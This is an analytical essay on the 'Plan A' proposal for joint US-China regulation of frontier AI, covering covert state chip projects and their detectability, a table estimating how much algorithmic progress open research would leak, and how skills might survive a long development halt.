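A state with its own AI industry wouldn't need to recruit abroad, and it could hide far more chips than a private group could. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, considered this case in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms-control deal in which the United States and China regulate frontier AI together so that neither has to race. Unlike the draft agreement, the plan would let developers keep building better models, but slowly.

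According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the planners think the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Plan A's supplement on covert projects estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the deal and did the job well. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. One branch of the scenario assumes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

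Numbers of this size are plausible. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, despite American export controls, smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, most likely about 660,000. However, no inspectors were looking for the chips inside China, whereas under Plan A there would be.

A project with 500,000 H100s would be hundreds of times larger than a small cluster. At 40% utilisation, it could do 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. It would also face engineering problems that small clusters avoid. If all its chips worked on a single run, it would have a fault about every four minutes at the rate Meta expects on its largest clusters. The state could assign experienced engineers to deal with this, so missing know-how would do little to stop the project directly. But more staff would mean more possible informants, which might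 help to expose it.

In its scenario, the AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. A reader of its blog objected that China might sign the deal and run a secret project anyway, because slowing the United States would be worthwhile even if the project failed. The estimate depends on legal projects continuing to advance with far more chips. Under a complete halt, a secret project would not have to keep ahead of legal projects, so it could take the lead with far fewer chips.

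### Openness and leakage

Plan A limits new training methods more strictly than it limits chips, because methods spread to secret projects. If a legal developer finds a method that halves the compute needed, a secret project may soon have it too, whereas doubling the developer's chips benefits only that developer. The drawback is that the world would hold a growing stock of chips, which companies could quickly turn to unrestricted research if the deal collapsed.

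The plan also calls for research to be public, which seems to contradict this caution. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that its second principle, after buying time, is total research transparency. Frontier projects would open nearly all their code, experiments and documents to everyone, but keep model weights and much of the training data inside guarded data centres.

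The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates what share of algorithmic progress would leak under this proposal and two stricter ones. The last column below is a separate calculation of how much a secret project would gain if legal developers made training ten times more efficient, assuming the leaked share applies on a logarithmic scale.

| Proposal | What leaves the data centre | Share leaked | Gain to a secret project |
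|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | nearly all research | 67% | 4.7 times |
| Filtered transparency | approved reports, and researchers who come and go | 47% | 3.0 times |
| Algorithmic security | almost no research, and researchers stay inside | 14% | 1.4 times |

The planners call these shares very rough and say they are not security experts. They still prefer openness because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If research were secret, governments would depend on advice from the companies they were regulating, whereas outside experts could check public research and point out mistakes. Openness would also give companies less reason to race for new methods, because their rivals would see them at once. The planners' main protection against leaks is to limit how many new methods anyone develops.

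This is a reasonable choice if the main danger is a state project with good engineers, which would probably get many of the methods anyway. In the table, keeping researchers' work behind a filter would reduce the gain only from 4.7 to 3.0. But openness would help inexperienced groups more than the table suggests. RAND's account of insights explains why a stolen idea is of limited use to someone without the rest of the pipeline, but here the rest of the pipeline would be public too. Novices could study the code, follow the loss curves of healthy runs and read how experts dealt with faults. Members of the public could also buy time in the research data centres and practise on frontier models.

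Plan A recommends steering developers towards progress that is hard to copy, such as large collections of task environments or software designed for particular chips, which could reduce this problem. Developers could also publish results and safety evidence immediately but delay releasing the training code and fault logs. This delay would reduce the outside checking that the planners want, so it would make more sense under a complete halt, when there are fewer new models to check.

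### Skills during a long halt

If a halt lasted for decades, know-how might fade, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued it could for nuclear weapons. The skill of running tens of thousands of chips together would probably go first, since nobody could legally practise it, but a small cluster doesn't need it. The draft would still allow approved runs below its limit, and engineers working on them would learn to clean data, choose settings and diagnose bad runs at the scale a small hidden programme would use.

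The published papers and code would survive a halt, but old software may not run on new chips without changes. Free software libraries also work well partly because developers keep fixing them. A group that kept old chips could use the old software, but MIRI notes that chips wear out, and replacements would be monitored under the agreement. Over twenty years, a small hidden group might therefore run short of working hardware while it still had the instructions it needed.

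Open-weight AI agents would also preserve some of the practical skill. Bomb designers take unwritten knowledge with them when they retire, but a model that can repair a training program today will still be able to in twenty years, with the same weaknesses, if somebody has the chips to run it. To keep new models from becoming better at this work, Scher suggests that an agreement could limit code to 5% of their training data and cap their scores on tests of AI research.
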